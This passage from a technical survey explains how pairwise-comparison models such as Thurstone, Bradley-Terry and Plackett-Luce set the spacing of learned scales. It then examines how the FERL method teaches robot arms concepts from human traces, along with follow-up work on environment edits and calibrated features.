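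The standard remedy is to penalise large values, which is equivalent to using a prior distribution that makes them improbable. This always gives a finite answer, but when the judgments are flawless, the spacing comes from the penalty. For example, with one correct comparison for each of the ten pairs of states on the trace, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every latent value, the most probable values are 1, 0.74, 0.5, 0.26 and 0 after rescaling to run from 1 to 0. The true values, 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, are much less evenly spaced. The nearly equal steps come only from the prior and from comparing each pair once.

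A milder failure occurs when no item in one group has been compared with any item in another. Each group then has its own zero, and comparisons within the groups cannot align them. If pairs are chosen at random from n items, the number of pairs must grow roughly like n log n to avoid this, which is far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a complete set. Fang and colleagues report that, at about this rate, the estimates also converge for all items at once.

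The models can also produce a scale where none exists. In rock-paper-scissors each option beats one of the others, so no set of latent values can reproduce the results. Five states have ten pairwise win rates, which either model has to fit with only four independent differences. Revelle notes in the documentation for a Thurstone scaling program that even random orders can fit almost perfectly, so a fitted scale needs tests beyond the fit statistic.

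### Whether win rates measure strength

Economists have argued for decades about whether the frequency with which a person chooses an option shows how strongly they prefer it. The case that it does rests on a theorem in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958), which gives conditions under which choice probabilities yield an interval scale even if no link function is specified.

Let p(a, b) be the probability of choosing a over b, where p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1. Debreu's main condition is that if p(a, b) is at least p(c, d), then p(a, c) is at least p(b, d). Differences follow the same rule, since for any numbers a, b, c and d, if a − b is at least c − d, then a − c is at least b − d. The other condition rules out jumps in probability. If some options are chosen over a with a probability lower than q and others with a higher one, some option must be chosen over a with probability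 exactly q. When these conditions hold, there is a function u such that p(a, b) is at least p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. For example, they require a person's judgments to be somewhat inconsistent in every comparison, however large the gap. Suppose A beats both D and E with probability 1. Since p(A, D) is at least p(A, E), the main condition requires p(A, A), which is 0.5, to be at least p(D, E). So D could not beat E more than half the time, even if D plainly has more of the quality being judged.

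Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, defend the idea that choices can reveal the strength of preferences, but they reject choice frequencies as the evidence. Their main objection is that the theorem's conditions do not include strength of preference. The theorem shows that the frequencies behave like differences between numbers, but showing that those numbers are strengths requires a separate argument. They add that the theory of random choice was developed for people who either lack a stable ranking or make errors in acting on it, and they find it strange to credit such people with a stable ranking of differences.

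They also use an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly toward the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly toward the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If each slight leaning is a probability of 0.52, Bradley-Terry adds the two small gaps on its scale and predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time, when in fact he always does.

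Thurstone's full law can explain the boy's choices. The bicycles are nearly identical, so his feelings about them fluctuate together, with a correlation r close to 1. The noise in their difference is therefore tiny, and even a small gap produces a win rate near 1. His feelings about the pony fluctuate separately, which makes comparisons with it noisy. On this account, the win rate depends on both the size of the gap and how comparable the items are, whereas Case V and Bradley-Terry attribute it entirely to the gap.

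The same thing could easily happen with mug positions. Neighbouring positions on one sweep of the arm differ only in distance from the laptop, so the owner can order them almost perfectly. She will find it harder to compare positions that are on opposite sides of the laptop and at different heights. If she judges both kinds of pair, the models will make the gaps along each sweep too large relative to the gaps between sweeps.

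Baccelli and Mongin think a different kind of choice does reveal strength of preference. In their example, a person who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Choosing the first trade suggests that the waffle iron improves on the toaster by more than the blender improves on the waxer. This is like asking the laptop's owner to compare two gaps, except that she would answer in words instead of by trading. But trades show only how much better one thing is than another, which can differ from how much more of a concept it has.

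*On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) raises a related problem in the models economists use to forecast choices. In the original theory, a person has a ranking on each occasion, and the ranking may change. If someone ranks option X first on three occasions out of five, the probability of choosing X is 3/5. Any monotone transformation of the utilities leaves that probability unchanged. To estimate the model, however, economists write utility as a fixed part plus random noise, as Thurstone did. Then only a change of zero point or unit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the fixed part looks like an interval scale.

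Batley accepts this as a working device, as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that the rankings can't support. Rankings can support an estimate of the rate at which a traveller would trade money for time. That rate is a ratio of two slopes of the same utility function, and any smooth increasing transformation of utility multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Rankings can't support forecasts of how much consumers lose when a price rises, because those forecasts use the sizes of utility differences. They also can't support a robot's reward that adds up separately learned concepts, because a transformation can stretch one concept's scale and leave the others unchanged.

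Debreu's theorem and his critics' objections can both be correct. Win rates can identify a scale that predicts further comparisons, and that scale has a definite spacing if the theorem's conditions hold. Whether the spacing matches the concept depends on whether noise is equal throughout the range and whether the comparisons are equally easy. There is some reason to doubt both for sweeps of a robot arm.

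### Which comparisons to ask for

Comparisons of close items determine spacing more precisely than comparisons of distant ones. Thurstone weighted each win rate by how precisely it determines the gap. In the simplest case the weight is z²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate and z is the height of the normal curve at the corresponding point. With equal numbers of comparisons, a win rate of 0.55 gets about nine times the weight of one of 0.99. Distant items are also likely to produce no upsets, in which case the data set no upper limit on the gap. Connecting distant items through intermediate ones works better, and it also avoids the part of the curve where the link functions disagree most.

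An *adaptive design* chooses each pair using earlier answers, since nobody knows in advance which items are close. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated six procedures on sets of 8, 16 and 32 sounds with known scores. They added normal noise to the scores and also reversed 10% to 40% of the judgments. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than choosing pairs at random, and sometimes did worse. Among the established procedures, a Bayesian method that picks the pairs expected to reduce uncertainty most gave the most robust scores. Their own method, which pairs sounds with similar current scores while keeping every sound connected to the rest, gave the best rankings and comparable scores. When noise was high, simple methods of this kind could beat the Bayesian one, possibly because noisy answers make it worse at predicting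 which pairs will be informative.

In newer simulations, too, the best design depends on the noise level. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) found that asking about the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise, choosing pairs by how much they were expected to spread the items apart, relative to the remaining uncertainty, worked better. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses, to simulate careless judges, had little effect on the rankings. However, these tests were mainly about ranking, and random answers shrink the estimated gaps between items even when the order stays the same.

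Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 data sets from educational assessment, which suggests that roughly 10 comparisons per item are generally enough for reliable scores. In that field, reliability mostly means that different groups of judges would produce similar results, which doesn't guarantee that the gaps between scores are accurate. Jayasinghe and colleagues also repeat a warning by the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive designs inflate the usual reliability statistic. A sensible precaution is to set aside some randomly chosen pairs and check the scale against those.

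Another way to get more comparisons from each question is to ask for the best and worst of several items. If someone judges that, of A, B, C and D, A has the most and D the least, the answer orders every pair except B and C, which is five of the six. With five items, one answer orders seven of the ten pairs. These pairs are not independent, because a single misjudgment of A can make three of them wrong. Fang and colleagues note that analysts often treat them as independent anyway, and that the estimates are usable even though the model is strictly false. However, the error margins will be too narrow unless analysts correct them.

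A trace has the same problem on a larger scale. The 4,950 pairs from one sweep of the arm come from one continuous movement, so they contain far less information about noise than 4,950 separate judgments would. The Plackett-Luce model handles a full ranking more carefully. It extends Bradley-Terry by assuming that a person picks the top item from the whole set, then the next from those that remain, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. A ranking of 100 positions therefore counts as 99 choices. The model still assumes that the owner makes each choice afresh, which she doesn't if she is just moving the arm outward.

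### Language models as judges

The case for asking for comparisons instead of scores is weaker when the judge is a language model than when it is a person. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models released in 2024 rate political texts on three graded concepts: fear of immigration in 334 survey answers, negativity in 935 campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. As the reference, they used a scale obtained by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to existing human comparisons of pairs of these texts.

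Asking a model directly for a score from 1 to 9 worked poorly, because the answers bunched at a few numbers. One model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparisons gave better measurements. Averaging the nine scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, gave even better rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model in the Qwen 2.5 family, which was given five worked examples before each task. The error is the root mean squared difference from the reference scale.

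| Concept | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Error, pairs | Error, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted scores ordered the texts better for all three concepts, but the scale from the model's pairs came closer to the reference values for two of them. That closer match may be partly due to a shared assumption, since both the reference scale and the scale from the model's pairs used the logistic link. Another link function would have changed the reference values at the extremes but barely changed their order.

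Pairs were more clearly useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained a much smaller model, DeBERTa, on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. After training on 2,000 pairs, its rank correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompting results. When they instead trained the same model to predict the fitted Bradley-Terry scores directly, it needed more data and its errors were less stable.

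## Learning a concept from traces with a neural network

A Thurstone or Bradley-Terry scale gives values only to the items that people compared. That is enough for 150 paintings, but a robot arm can reach far more positions than its owner could show it, so it needs a function that also gives sensible values to positions she never showed it. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the method for which Bobu and colleagues devised traces, this function is a small neural network. It takes 27 coordinates, which give the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, and outputs a single number, the estimate of φ(s).

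FERL starts when a person pushes the arm during a task. The robot estimates how well its existing concepts explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot stops and asks the person for traces of the missing concept. It then learns the concept, adds it to the reward with a weight of zero, and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

### From traces to training data

The traces should cover different parts of the space, so the laptop's owner varies the height and direction of the traces. Bobu and colleagues note that giving the same trace ten times would be no different from giving it once. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, the teacher starts with the cup upside down and turns it until it is upright. To teach the robot to keep its distance from someone, especially from the front, the teacher makes the traces in front of that person longer than the ones to the side.

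Each trace then becomes a set of ordered pairs. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. In every pair, the earlier state s should have a higher value than the later state s′. The *ordering loss* for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to this order:

−ln P(s beats s′) = ln(1 + e^−(φ(s) − φ(s′))).

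If the network gives both states the same value, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the value of s is higher by 2 and to 0.02 when it is higher by 4, but rises to 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the sum of these losses.

The ordering loss doesn't connect one trace with another. The network could make one trace fall from 5 to 3 and the next from 2 to 0 without putting a single pair in the wrong order. FERL therefore also pairs the start of every trace with the start of every other trace, and does the same for the ends. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends. Each of these 90 pairs has an *equivalence label*, meaning that the two states should have the same value. The loss for such a pair is

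−ln P(s beats s′) − ln P(s′ beats s).

This is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the two values directly, but got worse results.

With 4,650 ordered pairs and only 90 equivalence pairs, training could settle on a function that gives very different values to the starts of different traces, and likewise to their ends. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues put five copies of each equivalence pair in the data and multiplied its loss by ten. The 90 pairs together then have the weight of 4,500, nearly as much as the ordered pairs.

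The equivalence labels come from FERL's default assumption that every trace covers the concept's full range. The owner never judges two starting positions to be equal.

### Percentages and normalisation

The optional percentages at the two ends of a trace help when a concept has no path that falls steadily from its highest value to its lowest, or when a person wants to start halfway. FERL uses these percentages to adjust the equivalence loss. Suppose the person rates a starting state at 30% of the range. Before comparing this state with a start rated at 100%, FERL adds 70% of the network's current range to the state's value. The loss is then lowest when the state's own value is 30% of the way up the range. For a trace that stops early, FERL subtracts the end's percentage of the range from the end state's value.

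These percentages are the only information a person gives FERL about spacing. The other labels record only order and ties. Five of the six concepts in the experiments needed no percentages.

FERL also normalises the output. After each pass through the data, it records the largest and smallest outputs over all the training states and rescales the function so that these become the ends of its range. This is meant to make the weights in the reward comparable across concepts. With equal weights, going from the top to the bottom of "over the laptop" counts as much as going from the top to the bottom of "high above the table", whatever distances the traces covered. But a weight then depends on which states the person showed. If a later trace reaches a more extreme position and the robot retrains, the range grows and the same weight represents a different trade-off. Changing the weight can correct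 for a wrong unit but not for wrong spacing within a concept.

### Why 4,650 pairs are not 4,650 judgments

The 4,650 pairs in this example come from only ten movements by the owner, and her mistakes come in groups. If she starts one trace on the wrong side of the laptop and passes over it on the way out, dozens of pairs are wrong at once.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) breaks up a ranking more cautiously, putting each item in at most one pair. Under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs chosen this way are independent. A trace of 31 states yields only 15 such pairs, so ten traces yield 150. Even 150 probably overstates the number of independent comparisons in ten continuous movements.

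Using all the pairs does no harm if only the order matters. But the choice of pairs affects the spacing, even though the neighbouring pairs imply all the others.

### Where the spacing comes from

The Bradley-Terry model normally gets its spacing from varied win rates, which traces don't provide. FERL labels every pair of states in a trace as a win for the earlier one, whether the two are neighbours or at opposite ends, so every win rate is 1. Bobu and colleagues chose the Bradley-Terry formula because it tolerates some slips, but the labels don't show where slips are common and where they are rare, so the spacing has to come from somewhere else.

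The problem is easier to see if the values of the five states A to E are free numbers instead of a network's outputs. A flawless trace has no finite best values, so something has to limit them. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) suggests crediting both sides of each comparison with a small fraction of a win. The analyst sets the fraction by deciding how likely a player with one win and no losses should be to win again. A probability of 90% puts two otherwise unknown players 2.2 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 99% puts them 4.6 apart. The size of the gap is the analyst's choice, since the data are the same in both cases.

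A squared penalty, which is equivalent to the normal prior that gave nearly equal steps for A to E earlier, is more common. It adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared values to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each value is zero, which gives for every state s

λφ(s) = Σ (1 − P(s beats t)) − Σ (1 − P(t beats s)),

where the first sum runs over the states t that come after s and the second over those that come before it. When λ is large, all the values are close to 0 and every probability is close to 1/2. Then

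λφ(s) ≈ ½ × (number of states after s − number of states before s).

For A to E, the difference in brackets is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which rescales to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The true values don't appear in the calculation, so any other true spacing would have produced the same result. In a longer trace, a state with i states before it and n − i after it gets the value 1 − i/n, so the values are evenly spaced by rank. With five states, this even spacing hardly depends on the penalty's strength, since weaker penalties move B and D by only about 0.02.

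This result follows from Bobu and colleagues' ordering loss, though they do not report it. It is also a special case of a theorem that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, a paper on how language-model developers learn rewards from human comparisons. Under a squared penalty, an item's average win rate in the data equals its average win rate in the fitted model plus a multiple of its value. In a flawless trace, an item's average win rate depends only on its rank.

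Removing the penalty doesn't restore the true spacing. Training then relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the values a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear model can get every label right, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the widest margin. For free values, that solution makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given sum of squares, so the gaps between neighbours are all equal, as with a strong penalty. Soudry and colleagues also showed that this movement is extremely slow, so the spacing at the end of a real training run depends partly on when training stops.

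Other ways of setting up the same problem give very different spacing. The table shows the five values after rescaling.

| Pairs used | What limits the values | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True values) | | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All ten | Strong squared penalty | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All ten | Nothing, after endless training | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four pairs of neighbours | Strong squared penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
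| All ten | A floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When only neighbours are compared, B, C and D each win once and lose once, so their values end up almost the same. With a floor and a ceiling, B wins three of its four comparisons, and raising its value keeps reducing the total loss until it reaches the ceiling. A learner that computes the loss on outputs rescaled from 0 to 1 therefore tends to push the states' values towards 0 and 1. The learner has the complete order in every row, and the values differ only because the calculation was set up differently.

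*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) found the same problem in an earlier method called D-REX. D-REX imitates a person's demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitation, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It then learns a reward from this ranking with the same kind of pairwise loss. The paper proves that, with three noise levels, the reward for the middle one is exactly halfway between the other two, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give the same three rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%.

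They then measured how noise affects performance in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. The relationship was usually an S-shaped curve, which fitted the true scores with an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. To address this, they used the noise levels as numbers instead of just ranking them. A trace has no equally obvious number attached to each state. The robot could use the distance or the time since the start, but either choice would add an assumption about spacing.

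### What a network changes

A network can't set each state's value independently, because its output at one position constrains its output nearby. This constraint does much of what the penalty does. Bobu and colleagues did not measure where the spacing of their learned concepts came from, but it has at least three likely sources in their method.

FERL favors smooth concepts. Its network has only two layers of 64 units, and training mildly penalizes large weights, so a gradual change is easier to learn than an abrupt one. The ordering loss also favors gradual change. The definition of a trace allows ties, but FERL labels every pair as a win, so two equal values always give a higher loss than a small gap in the right direction. If a concept stays constant until the laptop's edge and then drops to zero, the robot would tend to learn a slope instead from a trace across the edge.

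Overlap between traces also affects what the network learns. Suppose one trace goes straight outward and reaches a position halfway through, while another wanders above the laptop first and reaches the same position three-quarters of the way through. Rank spacing would label that position 0.5 in the first trace and 0.25 in the second, so the network would learn a value in between. Overlap can also be informative. If the traces in front of a person are three times as long as those to the side, the equivalence labels imply that the concept falls three times as fast to the side. The labels identify which positions have equal amounts of the concept, but they don't determine how much the concept drops from one set of equal positions to the next.

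The spacing also depends on which states the robot records. Suppose it records them at regular time intervals while the owner leads the arm 30 centimetres outward, slowing down steadily until she stops. Halfway through the recording, the arm has already covered 22.5 centimetres. If the true concept falls linearly with distance, its value there is 0.25, but rank spacing gives 0.5. Just because the owner slowed down, the robot would learn the square root of the true concept over the whole trace.

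Pauses have a similar effect. If the owner rests at D long enough for the robot to record it four times, rank spacing raises C from 0.5 to 0.71, and the four copies of D average 0.36 instead of 0.25. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard estimate for language-model rewards is sensitive to near-duplicates in the same way. Their remedy gives less weight to items that closely resemble others. For a trace, the robot could keep only states evenly spaced along the path. The owner's speed would then no longer matter, but using rank spacing would mean assuming that the concept changes evenly with distance.

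### Six concepts on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real robot arm with seven joints. Someone familiar with the algorithm taught it six concepts whose true values the researchers had defined by formula.

| Concept | True value | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the robot's hand above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | 1 minus the cosine of the cup's tilt from upright | 20 |
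| Laptop | 0.3 m minus the horizontal distance to the laptop, but never below 0 | 20 |
| Laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop somewhere else in the test than in the traces | 40 |
| Personal space | Like the laptop, but extending three times as far in front of a person as to the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Highest above either of two objects, lower between them, and 0 beyond 0.2 m | 40 |

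They trained networks on different numbers of traces, with ten random selections of traces for each number. They compared each learned function with the true one at 10,000 positions spread evenly over the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by the average error of untrained networks, so a score of 1 means the robot has learned nothing.

With all the available traces, the network's errors were small compared with those of an untrained network. As the number of traces increased, the errors fell and depended less on which traces the network received. Four traces were enough for good results on the table and laptop concepts. The concept about two objects was the hardest, and ten traces taught the network its general shape but not the detail. When Bobu and colleagues gave the network only the nine coordinates it needed, those of the hand and the two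 objects, it learned the detail as well.

The main tests already used simplified inputs. The network received either positions or orientations, whichever the concept required, because it picked up accidental correlations when given both. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* later confirmed that FERL can learn the laptop concept from ordinary traces, but it fails when another object is always beside the laptop.

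These results are good evidence that FERL finds the right regions of space, but much weaker evidence that it gets the spacing of values right, because the concepts suit the method. As the expert leads the arm in a straight line away from the laptop, the true value falls by the same amount with every centimetre, until it reaches zero where the expert stopped. The same is true of the table, the other laptop test and personal space, and nearly true of the two objects. If the expert moved at a steady pace, spacing by rank would match the true spacing for all of these. Only the coffee cup's value, a cosine, is really curved. If the cup turns at a constant rate, the cosine never differs from a straight line by more than about 0.11 of the range. The network also receives that cosine directly as an input, so it doesn't have to learn the curve.

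A steeper concept would be a harder test, such as one where the owner's sense of danger halves with every 5 centimetres from the laptop. When this concept is rescaled to run from 1 at the centre to 0 at 30 centimetres, its true value at 15 centimetres is 0.11, while evenly spaced ranks give 0.5. Its traces would look exactly the same as those for the concept in the experiment.

### Teaching by novices

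Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues had to test people who didn't already know the algorithm with a simulated arm that participants dragged with a mouse, instead of the real one. The 12 participants, 11 of them men, were aged 18 to 30 and had technical backgrounds. They watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised for about ten minutes on a separate practice concept, then saw what the robot had learned. Each of them then gave ten traces for each of three concepts (table, laptop and personal space), with no feedback until they had finished.

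The concepts that novices taught had much lower errors than untrained networks. They were somewhat worse than those an expert taught in the same simulator, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). A test with 12 people could easily miss a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues do not claim that novices teach as well as experts.

Most participants said that they understood how their traces affected the result, and their main complaint was the mouse. Those who did better than average on all three concepts were also more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the outcome. A teacher's low confidence may therefore be an easy-to-collect sign that the robot has learned a concept badly, though the evidence is weak because the group was small.

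The participants also had an easier job than real owners would, because the researchers told them which concept to teach and showed them a picture of its true values. An owner who interrupts a robot has to work out what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues add that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to make a trace for them. They also expect concepts with sudden jumps, such as strict limits, to be cumbersome to teach.

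### Comparison with learning from demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested whether learning a concept separately leads to a better reward by comparing FERL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Their version assumes that the probability of a person choosing a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward. A neural network calculates the reward directly from the coordinates, so it has to learn the relevant concepts and their weights at the same time.

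In the first comparison, the robot started with two concepts and lacked a third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing concept and one of the existing concepts, and no weight to the other, which was included as a distraction. The rival method also had access to the two existing concepts. It received up to ten expert demonstrations, averaging 61 states each, while FERL received up to ten traces, averaging 31 states each, plus a push to set the weight.

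FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the rival method's in all three versions of the task and with every amount of data. Its error fell steadily as it got more traces, while the rival method did not improve consistently with more demonstrations. When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

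Their explanation is that demonstrations show only what the person wants the robot to do. A good demonstration avoids the laptop, so it contains little information about the area directly above the laptop, where a trace starts. A trace also orders the individual states, while a demonstration gives information only about the path as a whole. This explanation seems right, but it means the two methods received different kinds of information as well as different amounts. The researchers also matched the data by number of states, which may not reflect how much effort each method requires from a person.

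FERL still outperformed the competing method when novices taught it the missing concept in the simulator, even though the competing method still used expert demonstrations from the real arm. But an expert provided the pushes that set FERL's weights, so the novices did only part of the teaching.

The second comparison was harder because the robot started with no concepts. The true reward depended on the table alone, on the table and laptop, or on the table, laptop and personal space. FERL received up to 10 traces for each concept and one, two or three demonstrations to combine them. The rival method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

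With an expert teacher, FERL's rewards were again more accurate overall, although the rival method also learned a good reward when only the table mattered. Across all three tasks, the methods' planned paths did not differ significantly. The difference became significant when the researchers left out the table task, which they did after seeing the first result.

When novices taught all the concepts, FERL was no longer reliably better than inverse reinforcement learning. In the earlier comparison, only one term of the reward contained a novice's errors, because the robot's other concepts were exact. Now every term contained such errors, and the few demonstrations that FERL used to set the weights couldn't correct the concepts.

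Bobu and colleagues advise against reading too much into this result, because the rival method used expert data from a real arm while FERL used novice data from a simulator. They expect that people who could move the real arm would teach better concepts. The complaints about the mouse make that plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the simulator from that of inexperience. It does show that a poorly taught concept can cancel the benefit of teaching concepts separately. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should be able to reject such a concept, either by checking whether it helps explain the person's later demonstrations or by showing the person what it has learned and letting her decide.

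## Checking which concept the traces have taught

A flawless set of traces can still teach a robot the wrong concept. Suppose the centre of the laptop is 20 cm from the left edge of a table, and the owner leads the arm 30 cm to the right. The hand moves away from both the laptop and the left edge, and the arm unfolds. So "close to the laptop", "close to the left edge" and "arm folded" all put the recorded positions in the same order.

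Two concepts are *confounded* in a set of traces if they order the states within every trace alike but would order some other states differently. No question about order can reveal a concept's spacing, but one correct comparison between two states that confounded concepts order differently can rule out one of the concepts. However, those states may never occur in the traces.

Sometimes a different trace is enough to separate two concepts. If the owner also leads the arm to the left, the hand gets further from the laptop and closer to the edge. But "close to the laptop" and "close to the spot where the laptop is standing" match at every position the arm can reach, so more traces wouldn't separate them while the laptop stays in place. If someone then moved the laptop, the robot might avoid an empty patch of table and carry coffee over the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore recorded training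 traces with the laptop in several positions for their test with the laptop in a new place.

The accidental correlations that their networks picked up from positions and orientations together are also confounds. They made some concepts noticeably worse, including personal space, and cutting the description of a state from 97 numbers to 36 did not remove them. To address this, the researchers trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This chose the right inputs in about 85% of experiments. It only works if the accidental correlation fails to hold somewhere in the traces. If the laptop never moves, both halves contain the same confound, and a network that has learned the wrong concept will still do well on the second half.

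### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Ngui, McBeth and Amato propose a different kind of trace in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the objects around it, until the movement becomes acceptable. The successive scenes form a trace from most to least of the concept. The arm's posture and path stay the same, so they can't explain the change. They collect these traces in extended reality, where a person can safely put a virtual robot in a bad position or swap an empty cup for a full one.

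They compared four models, all of which learn from the order of states in a trace.

| Model | What it receives | How it combines the objects |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | Coordinates of the robot and the objects | One network takes all the numbers together |
| Relational | The hand's position relative to each object, the object's type and attributes (such as open or fragile), and the attributes of anything the robot is carrying | It scores each object separately, then takes a smoothed maximum |
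| Graph | Types, attributes and the relative positions of the hand, the objects and their corners | It passes information between objects and the hand in two rounds |
| SoftGraph | The same, with a limit on the influence of large or distant objects | It does this in one round |

The Relational model receives only relative positions, so it can't distinguish moving the laptop 10 cm to the left from moving the hand 10 cm to the right. It therefore can't learn "close to this spot on the table", whatever traces people give. This restriction helps with the laptop, but it would also prevent the model from learning that an owner wants one corner of the room left alone, unless some object marked the corner.

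In the first scenario, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. All four models learned this from ordinary robot traces, although Graph needed more of them. Only the Relational model learned much the same concept from object traces. Graph and SoftGraph gave high values to an area that was far too wide, and FERL learned only small regions directly above the laptop.

The second scenario added a cup beside the laptop, which the robot did not need to avoid. With robot traces, every model gave high values to the area around both objects, because the hand moved away from both at once. With object traces, in which the laptop moved away, the Relational model came close to the true concept. Graph and SoftGraph again learned areas that were too wide, and FERL never connected the concept with the laptop. Learning the concept in this scenario required both moving the right object and giving the model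 suitable inputs.

Object traces can have confounds of their own. When the laptop moves away from the hand, it also moves away from the cup. A graph model could learn "laptop beside a cup" instead, but the Relational model can't represent that concept. This confound is unlikely to be the main reason for the graph models' wide areas, because the wide areas appeared in the first scenario too.

In the third scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave the models robot traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. Training pushes all the states in a "no preference" trace towards the same value. FERL has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same concept for both cups. Graph and SoftGraph had almost no error with the closed cup, which suggests they are better at concepts that depend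 on an object's attributes.

Making the values equal does not determine what they should be, though. A concept that is 1 everywhere with a closed cup fits the "no preference" traces as well as one that is 0 everywhere. With the first concept, a robot that adds up the values along its path would penalize every extra moment with a closed cup. The owner could settle this by judging whether a closed cup above the laptop is equivalent to an open cup far away from it.

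The evidence for object traces is still limited. The researchers made all the traces themselves, ran five random seeds for each number of traces, and entered the objects' attributes by hand. They leave a user study to future work, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary owners would think to move the laptop when a robot has confused it with the cup.

### Asking when a concept matters

Context can also be confounded with a concept. If every trace shows a full mug, the robot can't learn whether an empty mug above the laptop is a problem. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues address this with *calibrated features*, published at the 2026 Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. A calibrated feature takes an existing concept, such as distance from the stove, and adjusts its value according to the rest of the state. If the stove is off, for example, every distance might get the same value. Nobody has to specify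 for the network which parts of the state are relevant context.

To teach the adjustment, a person judges in which of two states the robot better respects the distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are equal, which is evidence that the difference between them doesn't matter. If the robot's hand is right above a cold stove in one state and far from it in the other, "equal" suggests that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. If the states differ only in how sharp the utensil in the robot's hand is, "equal" suggests that sharpness doesn't matter for this concept. Training gives "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others.

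FERL's equivalence labels also teach the network what is irrelevant to the concept, but these labels are assumed. If the traces start at different heights above the laptop, the network learns that height doesn't matter there, even if the owner thinks a low cup is safer than a high one.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil to compare calibrated features with a method that learns shared features from people's preferences across several tasks. Both methods received 100 preliminary questions when one concept depended on context and 300 when three did. In the next stage, when the robot learned a new reward, calibrated features needed only a tenth as many preference queries. The saving therefore grows with the number of rewards that reuse the same concepts.

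When the robot had only 5 or 10 preference queries to learn from, its accuracy improved by up to 15 percentage points. In the best case, with five queries, it correctly predicted 80.2% of the simulated user's preferences, against 65.3% for the best rival. When all three concepts depended on context, the gains were between 3.9 and 9.8 points. Some of the larger gains with a single concept may come from the set-up, because the researchers knew which concept depended on context and aimed all the preliminary questions at it. The rival method had to learn this from general preferences.

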